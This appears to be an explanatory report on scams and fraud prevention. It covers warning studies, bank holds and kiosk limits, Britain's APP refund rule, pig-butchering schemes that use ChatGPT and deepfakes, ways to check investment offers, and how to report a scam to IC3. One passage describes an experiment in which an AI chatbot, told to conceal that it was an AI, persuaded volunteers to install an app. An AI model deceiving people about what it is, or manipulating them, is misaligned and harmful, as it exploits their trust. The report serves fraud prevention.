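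In an older experiment that came closer to a real scam, *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, Scheibe and colleagues (2014) warned past fraud victims by phone. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked in telemarketing called them with a mock scam. Fewer people accepted it if they had been warned, even when the warning described a different scam. Warnings about the same scam produced more outright refusals. These results give some support to a general slogan like "Take a Beat", but suggest that people also need to hear about particular schemes.

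Training at work has done worse. The UC San Diego Health study, which found no benefit from having recently taken an annual security course, also tested lessons that appear when an employee clicks on a simulated phishing link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months, randomly assigning them to different kinds of training or to none. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees. Most people spent a minute or less on the lesson.

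In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Lessons of this kind did not make them more resistant, and may even have made them more likely to click, but warnings attached to suspicious emails reduced clicking. A warning that appears when someone is about to make a mistake probably helps more than a lesson months earlier.

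Banks and payment apps show such warnings too, but there is little public evidence on how well they work. The email result may not carry over, because a scam victim, unlike an employee reading an email, may have the scammer on the phone explaining the warning away. Warnings before every transfer would also be wrong nearly every time, so customers would soon learn to tap through them.

### The case for putting more of the burden on companies

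If the effects of education fade and scammers can easily talk people past warnings, advice to individuals can't be the main defense. Most people meet a convincing scam only occasionally, and often when they are frightened. A bank sees thousands of them, and can notice that an account opened last week is receiving large sums from strangers. It can also delay a payment without persuading the customer of anything.

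Regulators increasingly take this view. Ireland's regulator wants banks to do more, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). In 2025, more than 10 percent of people in Ireland said a fraudster had cheated them, up from 3.9 percent in 2019.

When a bank or brokerage delays a payment, the customer doesn't have to remember to pause. British banks can hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In the United States, brokerage industry rules let firms hold suspicious withdrawals by customers aged 65 and over for an initial 15 business days. Holds can make honest customers miss a deadline on a house or a bill, so they make more sense for unusual payments than for all payments.

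### Limits on kiosks

American states have acted faster on cryptocurrency kiosks than on bank transfers. More than two-thirds of them have laws limiting kiosk transactions (State Bar of Wisconsin, *New Law Seeks to Protect Against Crypto ATM Fraud Schemes*). Arizona limits new customers to $2,000 a day and existing customers to $10,500, and requires on-screen warnings (Orrick, 2025, *Arizona’s cryptocurrency ATM law goes into effect*). Wisconsin limits all customers to $1,000 a day and requires operators to refund victims who report a scam (AARP, *New Crypto Kiosk Law Stops Criminals in Their Tracks*). Minnesota banned the machines from 1 August 2026 and requires their removal by the end of the year (Cirrone, 2026, *Minnesota's ban on crypto ATMs goes into effect*).

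Michael Gavigan, a lawyer at Wisconsin's financial regulator, told Wisconsin Public Radio that a daily limit on kiosk deposits gives victims several chances to realize what is happening, because the scammer has to keep sending them back. At $1,000 a day, a victim would need 29 days to deposit the average loss in the FBI's kiosk complaints, and during that time a relative might ask about the repeated trips to the gas station. But a scammer can get around the limit by switching to a courier or a bank transfer.

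Early results are encouraging but limited. Wisconsin's rules have reduced the number of kiosk scam complaints, according to Wisconsin Watch's *How much is Wisconsin's crypto ATM law limiting scams?* (2026). That doesn't necessarily mean there were fewer scams, since some victims may have paid another way.

Refunds have been small so far. Kiosk operators in Illinois returned $750,206 in response to 453 requests between August 2025 and October 2026, according to the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation's *Illinois Consumers Receive Over $750,000 in Refunds Under Digital Asset Kiosk Act* (2026). That is less than 4 percent of the $20.1 million in kiosk scam losses that Illinois residents reported to IC3 in 2025 alone, though the department takes the refunds as proof that the law is working. The average refund was $1,656, while the average reported loss was about $39,400.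 One reason is that the law guarantees full refunds only to new customers, and a victim who makes repeated payments may soon stop qualifying as one.

### Britain's reimbursement rule

Britain has gone much further than the United States in refunding people tricked into paying. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of what the British call authorized push payment (APP) fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. This gives the recipient's bank a financial reason, which it mostly lacked before, to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money.

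The best evidence on the rule comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. In the rule's first year, the average monthly value of these scams was about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments dropped from about 40,000 a month to 35,000. Firms that had the worst fraud rates before the rule improved the most, as one would expect if the rule was responsible.

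The consultancy could not prove that the rule caused the fall, because the rule applied to the whole market at once and left no unaffected banks for comparison. The data also ended in December 2025, before some victims of slow scams had noticed or reported them, which could make the fall look larger than it was.

Victims also got more of their money back, as firms refunded 65 percent of all APP losses, up from 54 percent. For claims that fall within the rule, firms refunded 88 percent of losses over the first 18 months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Individual firms refunded between 21 and 94 percent of losses, although differences in record-keeping explain part of that range.

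Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Their total refunds did not rise, because losses fell while the share they refunded grew. Frontier Economics estimates the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year, and considers this conservative because AI would probably have increased fraud without the rule.

APP losses rose by 22 percent in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The figures come from the banking trade group UK Finance, which counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, not when the payment was made. Frontier Economics used this difference to explain why UK Finance had reported more claims in 2025, since many could have involved investment scams from before the rule. That explanation is weaker for the first half of 2026, when the rule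 was more than a year old, so some of the increase probably reflects newer scams.

A copy of the British rule would also leave out a large share of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, because it excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and usually excludes transfers between a customer's own accounts. About three-quarters of those losses came from complaints that mention cryptocurrency.

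### The banks' reply

Critics in the industry argue that refunds compensate victims but don't prevent fraud. Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, told Payment Expert (2026) in February that Britain had built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". The evaluation later found that fraud had fallen, but she is still right that criminals keep the money when a scam succeeds.

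Banks also object that they see only the last step of a scam. Two-thirds of APP scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026), and UK Finance wants stronger obligations for technology and phone companies. It is reasonable to make those companies pay a share on these grounds, but that doesn't do much to justify exempting banks.

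The other objection is that customers who expect a refund will stop being careful, or will invent scams. British customers must therefore pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report if the bank requires one. Firms may also deduct up to £100 from a claim. They rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and the Payment Systems Regulator found no evidence of reckless behavior.

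This may be partly because only 24 percent of consumers know about the rule, so most could hardly have relied on it. Still, a refund doesn't undo the fear and shame of being cheated, and few people would accept those just to get their own money back. Some duty of care seems reasonable, as long as it doesn't mean blaming people for believing a convincing lie.

### When the pause fails

"Take a Beat" is advice for people who feel rushed. Someone who has spent three months chatting with a supposed investment adviser has had plenty of time to think, but most of their information came from the scammer. Another pause won't help unless they use it to talk to someone else.

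The FBI's Operation Level Up does this by contacting likely victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. It has reached more than 8,000 people since 2024 and reduced losses by more than $500 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $62,000 per person, though both savings figures depend on a guess about how much more people would have paid.

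Scammers also prepare their victims for anyone who might interrupt. They often coach people to get past the safeguards on kiosks, according to an Illinois press release posted on a state politics blog (Miller, 2026, *Question of the day*). They can also coach a bank customer to say that a large withdrawal is for a new car. The FBI tells people to watch for customers who seem confused, stay on the phone or get nervous when asked what the cash is for, but a well-coached customer may show none of these signs. The bureau also advises kiosk users to stop if the operator calls to say that a transaction looks like fraud, but a victim who believes the FBI is on the other line may well ignore the operator.

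Bank staff can improve their chances by asking the customer to hang up, and then asking whether anyone has told them what to say. If the customer still insists, banks in most places must either refuse the payment or let it through. In Singapore, police have also been able, since July 2025, to order banks to restrict the account of someone who appears to be sending money to a scammer and won't listen to warnings. The first order can last up to 30 days. This seriously intrudes on people's control of their own money, and the police will sometimes be wrong, but a mistaken restriction can be lifted, while a cryptocurrency payment usually can't be reversed.

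## Checking an investment offer or an online relationship

Someone who meets an investment adviser or a new partner online usually has weeks to check them. The most useful things to check are the platform and the money, because AI now helps scammers fake the person.

Investment fraud accounts for about 71 percent of the reported AI-related losses, and many of these schemes begin as a friendship or a romance. In a very common version, a scammer wins someone's trust over weeks and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. Criminals call this "pig butchering" because they fatten up the victim before taking everything. The FBI considers the term derogatory and calls the crime cryptocurrency investment fraud. In 2025 the FBI received 61,559 complaints about it, including cases that didn't involve AI, with losses of $7.2 billion, or about $117,000 per complaint.

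Gangs run many of these scams from compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, where they force trafficked workers to do the writing, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026). *Love, Lies, and Language Models* provides the best evidence on how the gangs use AI. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them low-level workers and many of them survivors of trafficking. From late 2024 the interviews also covered AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed in that period described using ChatGPT in their daily work. The researchers found the insiders through charities and personal contacts, so the sample may not be typical.

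### First contact

The scammer may send a text that looks like a wrong number, write to someone on a dating app or social network, or place an advertisement. The conversation soon moves to a messaging app such as WhatsApp, where the first site's moderators can't see it. A Malaysian trafficked to a compound in Myanmar described collecting each target's name, age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few chats. The team then decided whether the target was worth pursuing.

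AI lets scammers invent fake identities more quickly. Scam networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). The television station WPTV reported that they also used it to create fake investment websites and fake financial advisers. Some scam compounds were testing AI that words each "wrong number" text differently, but fewer than 35 percent of the insiders described such experiments.

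In December 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, sued seven companies over WhatsApp "investment clubs" and fake trading platforms that allegedly took more than $14 million. Many of the clubs' advertisements used deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals, according to The Record. Inside the groups, fake professors commented on the economy, and invented members posted doctored screenshots of successful trades. The FBI received about 1,600 complaints about investment clubs in 2025, with losses of $160 million.

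In their sales pitch, the clubs also falsely claimed that their trading tips came from AI "signals", The Hacker News (2025) reported.

### Weeks of conversation

The scammer then becomes part of the victim's daily routine, with frequent messages, shared interests and an invented life story. In one company of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff worked on making contact and building trust.

AI probably helps scammers most at this stage. At least three-quarters of the insiders described routinely using it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on the conversation so far. A scammer can reply fluently to a victim in Spanish or Arabic without speaking either language.

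OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes similar use by a Cambodian network, which used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to pose as police. Bîzgă's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (2026) reports that the network created fake personas, translated conversations and wrote promotional material. OpenAI sees only the scammers who use its products, so its reports can't show how common this is overall.

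The insiders also described brief "verification" calls in which the scammer uses face-swapping software to look like the person in the profile, so asking for a video call is a weak test.

In one experiment, 22 volunteers chatted with both an AI and a human partner for a week, and they followed the AI's request to install a harmless app more often than the human's. The experiment shows that an AI can keep up a friendly relationship for a week, but not that it would beat an experienced scammer, because the human partners had only six hours of training. Asking "are you a bot?" doesn't help much, since the researchers needed only one instruction to make the AI hide what it was.

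No insider described AI running a whole scam. The insiders said the main reason was that trafficked labor was still cheaper. That may be changing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia, partly with an automated chatbot.

### A platform that shows profits

Once scammers have gained a victim's trust, they mention their own success and recommend a trading website or app. They control the site and can make it show any balance. A worker in Cambodia had heard that a copy of such a site cost a little over $200, with versions for laptops, tablets and phones.

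American authorities seized 500 fake investment websites in one operation, according to WMAR's *You're on a hit list*. If the worker's price is typical, replacing all of them would cost a little over $100,000, less than the average victim reports losing.

Victims often start with small investments. WRTV's *Crypto balances skyrocketed, but cashing out was impossible* describes Karen and Michael, whose first investments seemed to multiply almost immediately. In the SEC's case, the platforms falsely claimed to have government licenses. No trading took place on the platforms, and the companies whose tokens they sold did not exist.

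AI can make a fake platform look more respectable. Adam Nasli of the broker comparison site BrokerChooser says it is now "trivially easy" to copy a broker's branding, and that AI can also fabricate a compliance certificate (Chowdhury (2026), in *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*). But criminals could copy websites long before generative AI, so AI probably matters less for the fake platform than for the conversation with the victim.

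### Larger deposits, then fees to withdraw

Once the account shows profits, the scammer asks for more money. Defendants charged in San Diego allegedly urged victims to borrow from friends and family and take out loans, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). Some fake platforms offer loans themselves. Often the scammer starts to rush the victim only at this stage, by presenting an opportunity that will soon pass.

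Senior scammers usually take over at this point. Insiders said the work required improvisation and was too important to leave to AI, so the stage at which victims send the most money is the least automated.

When the victim tries to withdraw, the platform freezes the account, reports an error or demands "taxes" and fees. Suppose someone has deposited $100,000 and the screen shows $400,000. The platform demands a 15 percent tax on the $300,000 gain, or $45,000, before it will release anything. The $400,000 doesn't exist, so paying would raise the victim's loss from $100,000 to $145,000, though it seems sensible to someone who believes the balance is real.

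Eventually the platform or the scammer's profile goes offline for good, a pattern that *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) describes from victims' accounts, abuse reports and news stories. Some victims then meet a recovery scammer, who offers to get the money back for a fee.

### Couriers who collect the cash

The FBI alert of 15 June 2026 covers a variation in which scammers send someone to collect cash from the victim, who is usually elderly. A scammer poses as someone looking for a business or romantic relationship, or as a cryptocurrency expert, and persuades the victim to download a trading app. The victim wires money to bank accounts in the United States and abroad, believing the accounts belong to the platform, and sees false returns on a website.

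Real banks may block these transfers. The scammer then tells the victim to hand over cash, either to continue investing or to pay "fines" before withdrawing. Alternatively, the fake exchange says it has "flagged" the victim's account, and the scammer suggests using a courier to get around the problem.

The courier meets the victim at home or in a public place. Beforehand, the scammer gives the victim a password or the serial number of a dollar bill. The courier gives the password or shows the matching bill, and the victim hands over the cash. The balance on the fake platform then goes up. If the victim tries to withdraw it, the scammer demands taxes and penalties and sends another courier.

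The matching bill works much like a family code word. It proves that the courier comes from the person who supplied the number, but that person is the scammer. A victim who checks the bill carefully may feel safer without having learned anything about the investment.

The alert gives six pieces of advice:

- Protect personal and banking information, and don't give strangers your address or meet them to hand over cash or valuables for an investment.
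- Stop replying to an unknown person once it is clear that they have the wrong number.
- Be suspicious of unexpected contact, and verify the person's identity through third parties.
- Beware of "love bombing", in which someone quickly showers you with praise and affection to win your trust.
- Don't click on unexpected pop-ups, links or attachments, or call a number they contain without verifying it first.
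- Before investing, search for reviews, articles and forum posts about the platform. Search for its web address, details from its pages and screenshots of the app as well as its name.

The FBI also asks victims to report the scam to IC3 and gives a Justice Department hotline (833-372-8311) for people aged 60 and over who need help with the form.

The alert does not mention AI, and the scheme does not require it. A scammer could still use AI for the messages sent before the courier arrives, and the same precautions would apply.

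Payments collected in person can be very large. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints about couriers who collect gold, with losses of $311.8 million, an average of about $430,000 per complaint. It links those cases mainly to related scams involving fake tech support and fake officials, so the total doesn't measure in-person payments in investment or relationship scams.

### The false Steve Burton

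Abigail believed she was in a relationship with the soap opera actor Steve Burton. She was never shown a trading platform, but her case shows how hard it is to persuade someone that they are being scammed once they trust the scammer. Knutsson, who interviewed her daughter, Vivian Ruvalcaba, gives the fullest account in *LA woman scammed out of $81K and condo by fake celebrity impersonator*.

The scammer wrote to Abigail on Facebook and soon moved the conversation to WhatsApp. She told nobody, including her husband. The scammer claimed to have lost several properties in the Los Angeles fires, and she thought he needed money to buy a home for the two of them, according to Soap Opera Digest. She sent money orders, Zelle payments, cash and bitcoin. Her daughter later found a sandwich bag with about 110 gift cards worth $25 to $500 each. The family reported a loss of at least $81,304 to police.

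Ruvalcaba learned of the relationship only when she threatened to go to the police. Her mother then showed her the video in which "Burton" called her "my queen". Ruvalcaba knew at once that it was AI and told her so. The website Suggest reported that Abigail asked how it could be AI when it had his face and voice and she watched him on television all the time. She also thought their phone calls proved that he was real.

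The scammer then pressed her to sell her condo so they could buy a beach house. She sold it in less than three weeks for $350,000, when similar homes were worth about $550,000. Her husband lived there but did not sign the documents. She was days away from sending another $70,000 when her daughter found out and stopped the transfer. The couple have since lost their home and are suing over the sale.

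Ruvalcaba has said publicly that her mother has bipolar disorder and was in a manic phase at the time. The case is therefore a poor guide to how most people would respond to a deepfake, but secrecy and gradually larger requests are common in scams of this kind.

The daughter's warning may have failed partly because it was about the video, which her mother found convincing, and watching it again could not settle the argument. Asking about the money, such as why a television star needed 110 gift cards, might have worked better, but it might also have failed because the scammer had a story ready. Stopping the transfer protected the $70,000 even though Abigail had not changed her mind.

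### How the June guidance fits this pattern

Parts of the June guidance would have helped Abigail. Burton is a real person, so she could have contacted his representatives. She also paid with gift cards and cryptocurrency, which the FBI warns about.

The guidance fits a typical investment scam less well. One scam worker in Myanmar posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details. When the persona is invented, the target has no official channel for checking it and no real person to call back.

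The scammer may not make an urgent demand for weeks. When the scammer does ask for money, the transfer looks like a deposit into the victim's own account, so the victim may not feel they are paying anyone. The warning about cryptocurrency is sound, but someone who has decided to invest in cryptocurrency expects to use it.

Posting fewer voice recordings and videos does little to prevent these scams, though hiding signs of wealth or loneliness might help a bit, since scammers look for both. Quick reporting helps only after the victim realizes what is happening.

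The FBI's older rule against sending money to people known only online would have covered most of these cases. Much of the courier alert also applies to them, although it came out while news sites were repeating the June guidance.

### Checks that fit better

A victim can check a firm even when they can't check the person recommending it. In the United States, they can start with the SEC's Investor.gov website and BrokerCheck, a database run by the brokerage regulator FINRA. Nasli says a firm missing from the SEC and FINRA databases is almost certainly a scam. That may be too strong for cryptocurrency companies, some of which hold other licenses, but nobody should send savings to a firm that no regulator can confirm.

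Scammers use the names of real brokers, so finding a name in the database isn't enough. The investor should also call the firm on the number listed there and ask whether it runs this platform and employs this adviser.

It is also worth searching for the exact web address. The FBI's *Investment Fraud Scheme Involving Cryptocurrency and Travel to Europe* (2026) warns of addresses that differ from a large investment company's by a few letters or have an unusual ending. A free domain lookup usually shows the address's registration date. If a firm claims ten years in business but its address is two months old, that is a strong reason to stay away. Finding no complaints proves little, since the site may be too new to have any.

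The same alert describes how some scammers pose as European venture capitalists, negotiate with American startups for months and sign contracts. Their websites have fake awards and biographies that the FBI calls "Superintelligence-generated", apparently meaning written by AI. They invite the founders to Amsterdam or Barcelona to finalize the deal, and usually ask for proof of cryptocurrency holdings worth at least 10 percent of the investment. Paperwork and even a trip to meet the investor are therefore poor evidence that an offer is real.

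It also helps to ask someone outside the conversation, such as a relative, a bank employee or an adviser whom the scammer didn't recommend. Other members of an investment group don't count, because they may all be fake. If a bank refuses a transfer, the customer should ask the bank why before accepting the scammer's explanation.

Testing an investment platform by withdrawing a small amount can badly mislead people. Some scammers allow early withdrawals to build confidence, according to the FBI's *Operation Level-Up* (2025). Suppose a victim deposits $1,000, sees the balance grow to $1,300 and withdraws $200. The scammer pays the $200 out of the victim's own money and is still $800 ahead. If the victim then deposits $50,000, the scammer has given up only $200 to get it. Even getting back the whole of a small deposit proves little, because a scammer can return it in the hope of a larger one.

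A demand for more money before a withdrawal is much better evidence of fraud. Anyone who gets one should treat it as proof and stop paying. A real broker can deduct any fee from the balance, and investors pay tax on their gains to the government, not to the trading platform.

Checking a romantic partner is harder. An image search may find a stolen photograph, but it won't find a source for a face that AI has just generated. People can still protect their savings without knowing whether the partner is real. They can keep talking but refuse to send money or invest on the partner's advice. A scammer will probably lose interest, since workers in the scam compounds drop people who seem unlikely to pay.

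### Operation Level Up

All these checks depend on the victim having some doubt, and many victims have none. The FBI created Operation Level Up in January 2024 to find these people while they are still paying.

*FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* (Ward, 2025) describes how the FBI finds and warns victims of cryptocurrency scams. Investigators start with wallets that receive stolen money. They trace payments back through the blockchain, the public record of transactions, and ask exchanges and other companies to help identify the senders. The FBI also uses IC3 complaints, so one victim's report can help agents find others. A specially trained agent then calls the victim, explains the scam and suggests what to do next. Supervisory Special Agent Julia MacBeth said the agents are trying to "disrupt everything that [victims] believe is true".

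The table shows the running totals that officials have given since the operation began.

| Date | People notified | Share unaware of the scam | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | More than 4,300 | About three-quarters | More than $285 million |
| 30 June 2025 | 6,475 | 77% | Nearly $401 million |
| April 2026 | Almost 9,000 | Not given | $562 million |
| November 2026 | Over 11,000 | Not given | More than $690 million |

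The June 2025 figures come from the law firm Orrick (2025), and those for April 2026 from the IRS. The last row comes from the Justice Department (2026), which quotes FBI Director Kash Patel. He credited the results to "Operation Blackout" and did not mention Level Up. The savings per person are about $63,000, almost the same as in April, so this is probably the same count under a new name.

The FBI estimated savings of $225.9 million for 2025 alone. Of the people it notified that year, 78 percent didn't know they were being scammed. That is unsurprising, because agents look for people who are still sending money. It doesn't mean that 78 percent of all victims are unaware at any given time.

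Agents called in time to stop one man from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings and one woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. They also referred 38 people to specialists for suicide intervention. Whoever makes calls like these needs to be able to deal with the victim's distress as well as the money.

The operation is still small compared with the fraud, and its estimated savings for 2025 equal about 3 percent of the cryptocurrency investment losses reported that year. But it reaches people whom general advice did not reach, and it can do so before they lose all their money.

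The call can look like a scam, because a stranger claiming to be from the FBI says the victim's money is in danger. The FBI admits that some victims are reluctant to believe the caller. Its agents offer a way to confirm who they are, and they never ask for personal information, money or a transfer to a new account. An impostor could also offer a fake way to confirm their identity, so the call-back check is safer.

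Scammers may tell victims to ignore the FBI, or coach them on how to respond to it. An adviser or partner who does this is almost certainly part of the fraud.

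## Reporting a scam and trying to recover the money

People who realize they have paid a scammer should call their bank first, then immediately report the scam to the FBI. The June guidance told them to do both quickly, because a bank can only freeze money that is still in an account. A report made too late to save the money may still protect someone else.

### The first few hours

The order of the steps below draws on FBI advice and on *The Scam May Be AI, But The Loss Is Real*, a guide from the U.S. Postal Inspection Service, the Postal Service's law enforcement arm.

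1. Stop replying to the scammer. Save the messages before blocking the account, and don't say that you are going to the FBI.
2. Call the bank, card issuer, payment app or cryptocurrency exchange that sent the money, and ask it to stop or reverse the payment.
3. File a complaint with IC3 by typing www.ic3.gov into the browser's address bar.
4. Keep the original emails, texts, receipts and bank records, since investigators may ask for them later.
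5. Change any password the scammer may know, and turn on multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. If the scammer has your Social Security number or similar details, ask the credit bureaus for a freeze, which makes it hard for anyone to borrow in your name.

The fifth step is urgent if the scammer can get into a bank account. The FBI says one account takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks, so the customer should start the call by asking the bank to lock the account.

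The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims who sent money by bank transfer to request a recall and a "Hold Harmless Letter or Letter of Indemnity". In such a letter, the sending bank promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if returning the money turns out to be a mistake. Without that promise, the receiving bank has good reason to hesitate before taking money out of its own customer's account.

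The Postal Inspection Service also tells victims to report to the FTC and to the platform where the scammer contacted them. Both reports are worth filing, but they can wait until after the IC3 complaint. The FTC uses reports to find patterns and build cases, but doesn't try to recover individual payments.

Advice differs on when to call the local police. The Postal Inspection Service suggests calling them after a large loss or a threat, while AARP recommends reporting any fraud to them at once. The FBI tells people scammed by fake officials to file both a local police report and an IC3 complaint. Anyone who is in danger or expecting a courier at the door should call the police first. For a small online loss with no threat, contacting the bank and IC3 is more urgent.

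### What to put in the complaint

The third of the complaint form's seven steps, which covers payments, is the most useful. The table lists the details to gather for each payment method, based on the IC3 form and guidance from the FBI and the Treasury.

| How the money was sent | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Names and numbers of both accounts, both banks and their countries, routing or SWIFT code, date, amount and currency |
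| Cryptocurrency | Sending and receiving wallet addresses, transaction hash, type and amount of currency, date and time, exchange used |
| Cryptocurrency kiosk | The same details, plus the operator's name and the machine's street address |
| Payment app | The email address or phone number linked to the recipient's account, date and amount |
| Gift card | Brand of card, date and amount |

A wallet address shows where cryptocurrency went, and a transaction hash identifies a single transfer. Victims should copy and paste these long strings of letters and numbers, because one wrong character makes a string useless. People who can't find these details should report anyway, according to the FBI's guidance for cryptocurrency victims.

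The complaint should also include the names, phone numbers, email addresses, websites and apps the scammer used, and how the contact began. It should not include the victim's Social Security number or date of birth.

The Office for Victims of Crime tells people to fill in the form on a laptop or desktop computer, not a phone or tablet. They can't upload screenshots. They also can't save a half-finished form, so it is safer to write the text in a separate document first. The form has room for ten payments. After submitting it, they get one chance to print or save the confirmation page, which has the reference number they need to add anything later.

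The same office says victims may describe their payments in a text box instead of filling in the individual payment fields. That is poor advice for anyone hoping to stop a recent transfer, because an automated system picks out complaints for the FBI team that requests freezes, and the FBI calls it "vital" that banking details appear in the fields provided. Victims with too many payments to list should enter the most recent ones first.

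Victims aged 60 or over can get help with the form from a Justice Department hotline (833-372-8311), called both the Elder Justice Hotline and the National Elder Fraud Hotline. It is open from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time, Monday to Friday. Someone who discovers a fraudulent transfer on a Friday evening shouldn't wait for it to reopen. A relative can file the complaint on the victim's behalf.

### How the FBI asks banks to freeze a transfer

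IC3's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, tries to freeze stolen money before the scammer can withdraw it. The FBI calls the process the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The team first checks that a complaint is complete and meets certain thresholds. If the money went to an American account, the team sends the details to its contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. If the money has already moved to another bank and the team knows which one, it can ask that bank too.

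For transfers abroad, the team passes the case to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and to the FBI's office in the country concerned, according to the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process*. FinCEN then asks its foreign counterpart to stop the money and send it back. Victims can't apply to FinCEN directly, so they need to file a complaint with IC3 or a Secret Service field office.

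These are requests, and the receiving bank or foreign authority may refuse them or act too late. FinCEN has the best chance of stopping a wire when law enforcement learns of it within 72 hours (FinCEN, 2026). The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported FBI advice that filing a report within 24 hours can significantly improve the odds. Neither figure is a deadline, and filing is still worthwhile after both have passed.

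The FBI doesn't publish its current thresholds. In 2019 the process covered only international wires of at least $50,000 sent within the previous 72 hours, according to *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), an article from the title insurance trade group ALTA. It now also covers domestic transfers, and the FBI asks people to file a report whatever the amount.

The table shows the team's results for 2025. The amount at stake abroad is the FBI's total minus its domestic figure.

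| Destination | Cases | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,574 | $833.0 million | $507.0 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331.0 million | $172.0 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,163.9 million | $679.0 million | 58% |

The FBI's 58 percent "success rate" applies only to cases the team took on. IC3 received more than a million complaints that year, about 260 for each of those cases. The frozen money equals about 3 percent of all reported losses.

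The cases also tend to be large, with an average of about $233,000 at stake in domestic cases and $1 million in international ones, compared with about $39,900 in the average AI-related complaint. The team handles smaller losses too. Its 642 cases with victims aged 60 and over averaged about $102,000, and it froze half of the total.

Only 64 of those 642 cases involved investment fraud, although people in that age group filed 16,926 investment complaints. Many victims of investment fraud pay in cryptocurrency, which no receiving bank can freeze, or discover the scam too late. But some send ordinary wires, and agents working on Operation Level Up have used the process to get several of those reversed.

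### A bank transfer reported within a day

Suppose a man wires $20,000 on Tuesday afternoon to a "safe" account at another American bank. On Wednesday morning he tells his daughter, who recognizes the scam. By noon he has called his bank, asked for a recall and an indemnity letter, and filed an IC3 complaint with both account numbers.

The Recovery Asset Team contacts the receiving bank that afternoon. By then the scammer has sent $8,000 to a second bank, but the first bank freezes the other $12,000 and tells the team where the rest went. The team asks the second bank to freeze the $8,000, but someone has already withdrawn it in cash. The man has a good chance of getting back $12,000, or 60 percent of his money, which is close to the share frozen in domestic cases in 2025.

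His loss is small compared with those in most of the team's cases, so the team might not take his case. He would then depend on the recall, so he shouldn't treat the IC3 complaint as a substitute for calling the bank.

A case from August 2025 shows why a victim needs to both tell the bank and file a complaint with IC3. Home buyers wired more than $449,000 after getting an email that appeared to come from their attorneys. They told their bank, and the real attorneys tried to reach the receiving bank without success. After the buyers filed with IC3, its team requested a freeze, and the receiving bank replied that the full amount was still there and on hold.

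### Cryptocurrency reported after a month

Suppose a woman buys $20,000 in cryptocurrency on a genuine exchange and sends it to a fake trading platform. A month later, the platform demands a "tax" before she can withdraw, and she realizes it's a scam. She tells the exchange, which can block the scammer's address for other customers but can't cancel her transfer.

Her complaint gives the receiving address and the transaction hash, which investigators can use to follow the coins on the blockchain. But after a month the scammer has probably moved them through several wallets and sold them. The FBI's *Cryptocurrency* warns that tracing gets harder when coins reach exchanges in countries with lax laws against money laundering. She most likely won't get any money back soon, and may never get any.

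For a victim who paid in cryptocurrency, the best hope of recovering the money is that the authorities later seize it. The FBI's *Seizure of approx. $225MM worth of cryptocurrency related to Crypto Confidence Scams* (2025) is a web page for possible victims of one laundering network, which has more than 400 suspected victims worldwide. They can enter the wallet addresses they paid to check for a match. Those with a match must then file a formal petition with evidence such as exchange records, bank statements and proof that they owned the sending wallet. Someone who had deleted these records would struggle to make that claim, so the records are worth keeping for years.

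### Frozen money and returned money

A freeze stops the money from moving but doesn't return it to the victim. The bank or a court may first have to decide who owns it, which can be difficult when one account holds payments from several victims. The FBI blurs this difference in its domestic fact sheet by calling the share of money frozen, 61 percent, a "recovery rate".

FinCEN reports the money it stops separately from the money it recovers. Between 20 January 2025 and mid-April 2026, its program stopped more than $268.2 million in stolen transfers abroad and recovered $157.3 million, or about 59 percent of the amount stopped. Some of the rest may still be recovered. If victims got back the same share of the money the FBI froze in international cases in 2025, they would recover about 30 percent of the money at stake, compared with the 52 percent that was frozen. This is a rough estimate because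 the FinCEN and FBI figures cover different periods. The FBI doesn't publish how much frozen money returns to victims of domestic transfers.

### What a report does when the money is gone

Even when there is little hope of recovery, a report may protect other people, as Machtinger argued in the remarks that The Independent quoted.

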